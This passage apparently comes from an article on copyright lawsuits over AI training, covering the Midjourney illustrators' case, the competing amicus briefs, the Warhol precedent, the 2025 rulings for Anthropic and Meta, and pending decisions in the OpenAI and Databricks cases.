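Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who supports broad fair use, told *Fortune* that the list changed little legally. "We always knew that Midjourney copied a bunch of stuff," she said, adding that the question was whether it was allowed to. She pointed out that copyright protects individual works but not styles. She also argued that the value of a training collection comes from the whole collection, not any one picture.

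In October 2026, Midjourney and Runway submitted a 35-page amicus brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, which authors and news publishers are suing in New York over the training of language models. Midjourney and Runway argued that generative AI encourages human creativity and that the public benefits of training on copyrighted work weigh strongly in favour of fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

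The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues the opposite in its brief. It denies that training is transformative and says that, even if it were, this would not settle the matter. It also points to an existing market for training licences. If developers can buy permission, copying without it costs creators a licence fee as well as possible sales.

The group relies heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The court ruled against the Warhol foundation, which had licensed the portrait to a magazine without paying Goldsmith. The Alliance's chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, said after the decision that AI developers could "no longer rely on fair use arguments". Tushnet replied that the Warhol case was about an artist's use of a single picture, while the Midjourney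 case is about learning from an enormous number of them. Later rulings have shown that Kupferschmid was too confident.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training language models. Neither decision approved all AI training. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, explains that the ruling for Meta depended on the evidence presented. The judge in that case thought it hard to justify copying books without permission to build a hugely profitable tool that could produce endless competing works. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a search tool on a competitor's legal summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

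The judge's comments in the Meta case may help illustrators if they can show that generated pictures are replacing their work. Holz's promotion of artists' names could support that argument, because it suggests that Midjourney expected customers to want imitations of particular artists. The plaintiffs would still need evidence of lost sales or commissions. Midjourney could answer that copyright law does not prevent competition from pictures in a similar style.

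Other courts may decide related questions well before Orrick does. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein will soon consider whether OpenAI's training was fair use, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). A hearing in authors' similar case against the software company Databricks is due on 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Both cases concern text, and neither decision would bind Orrick.
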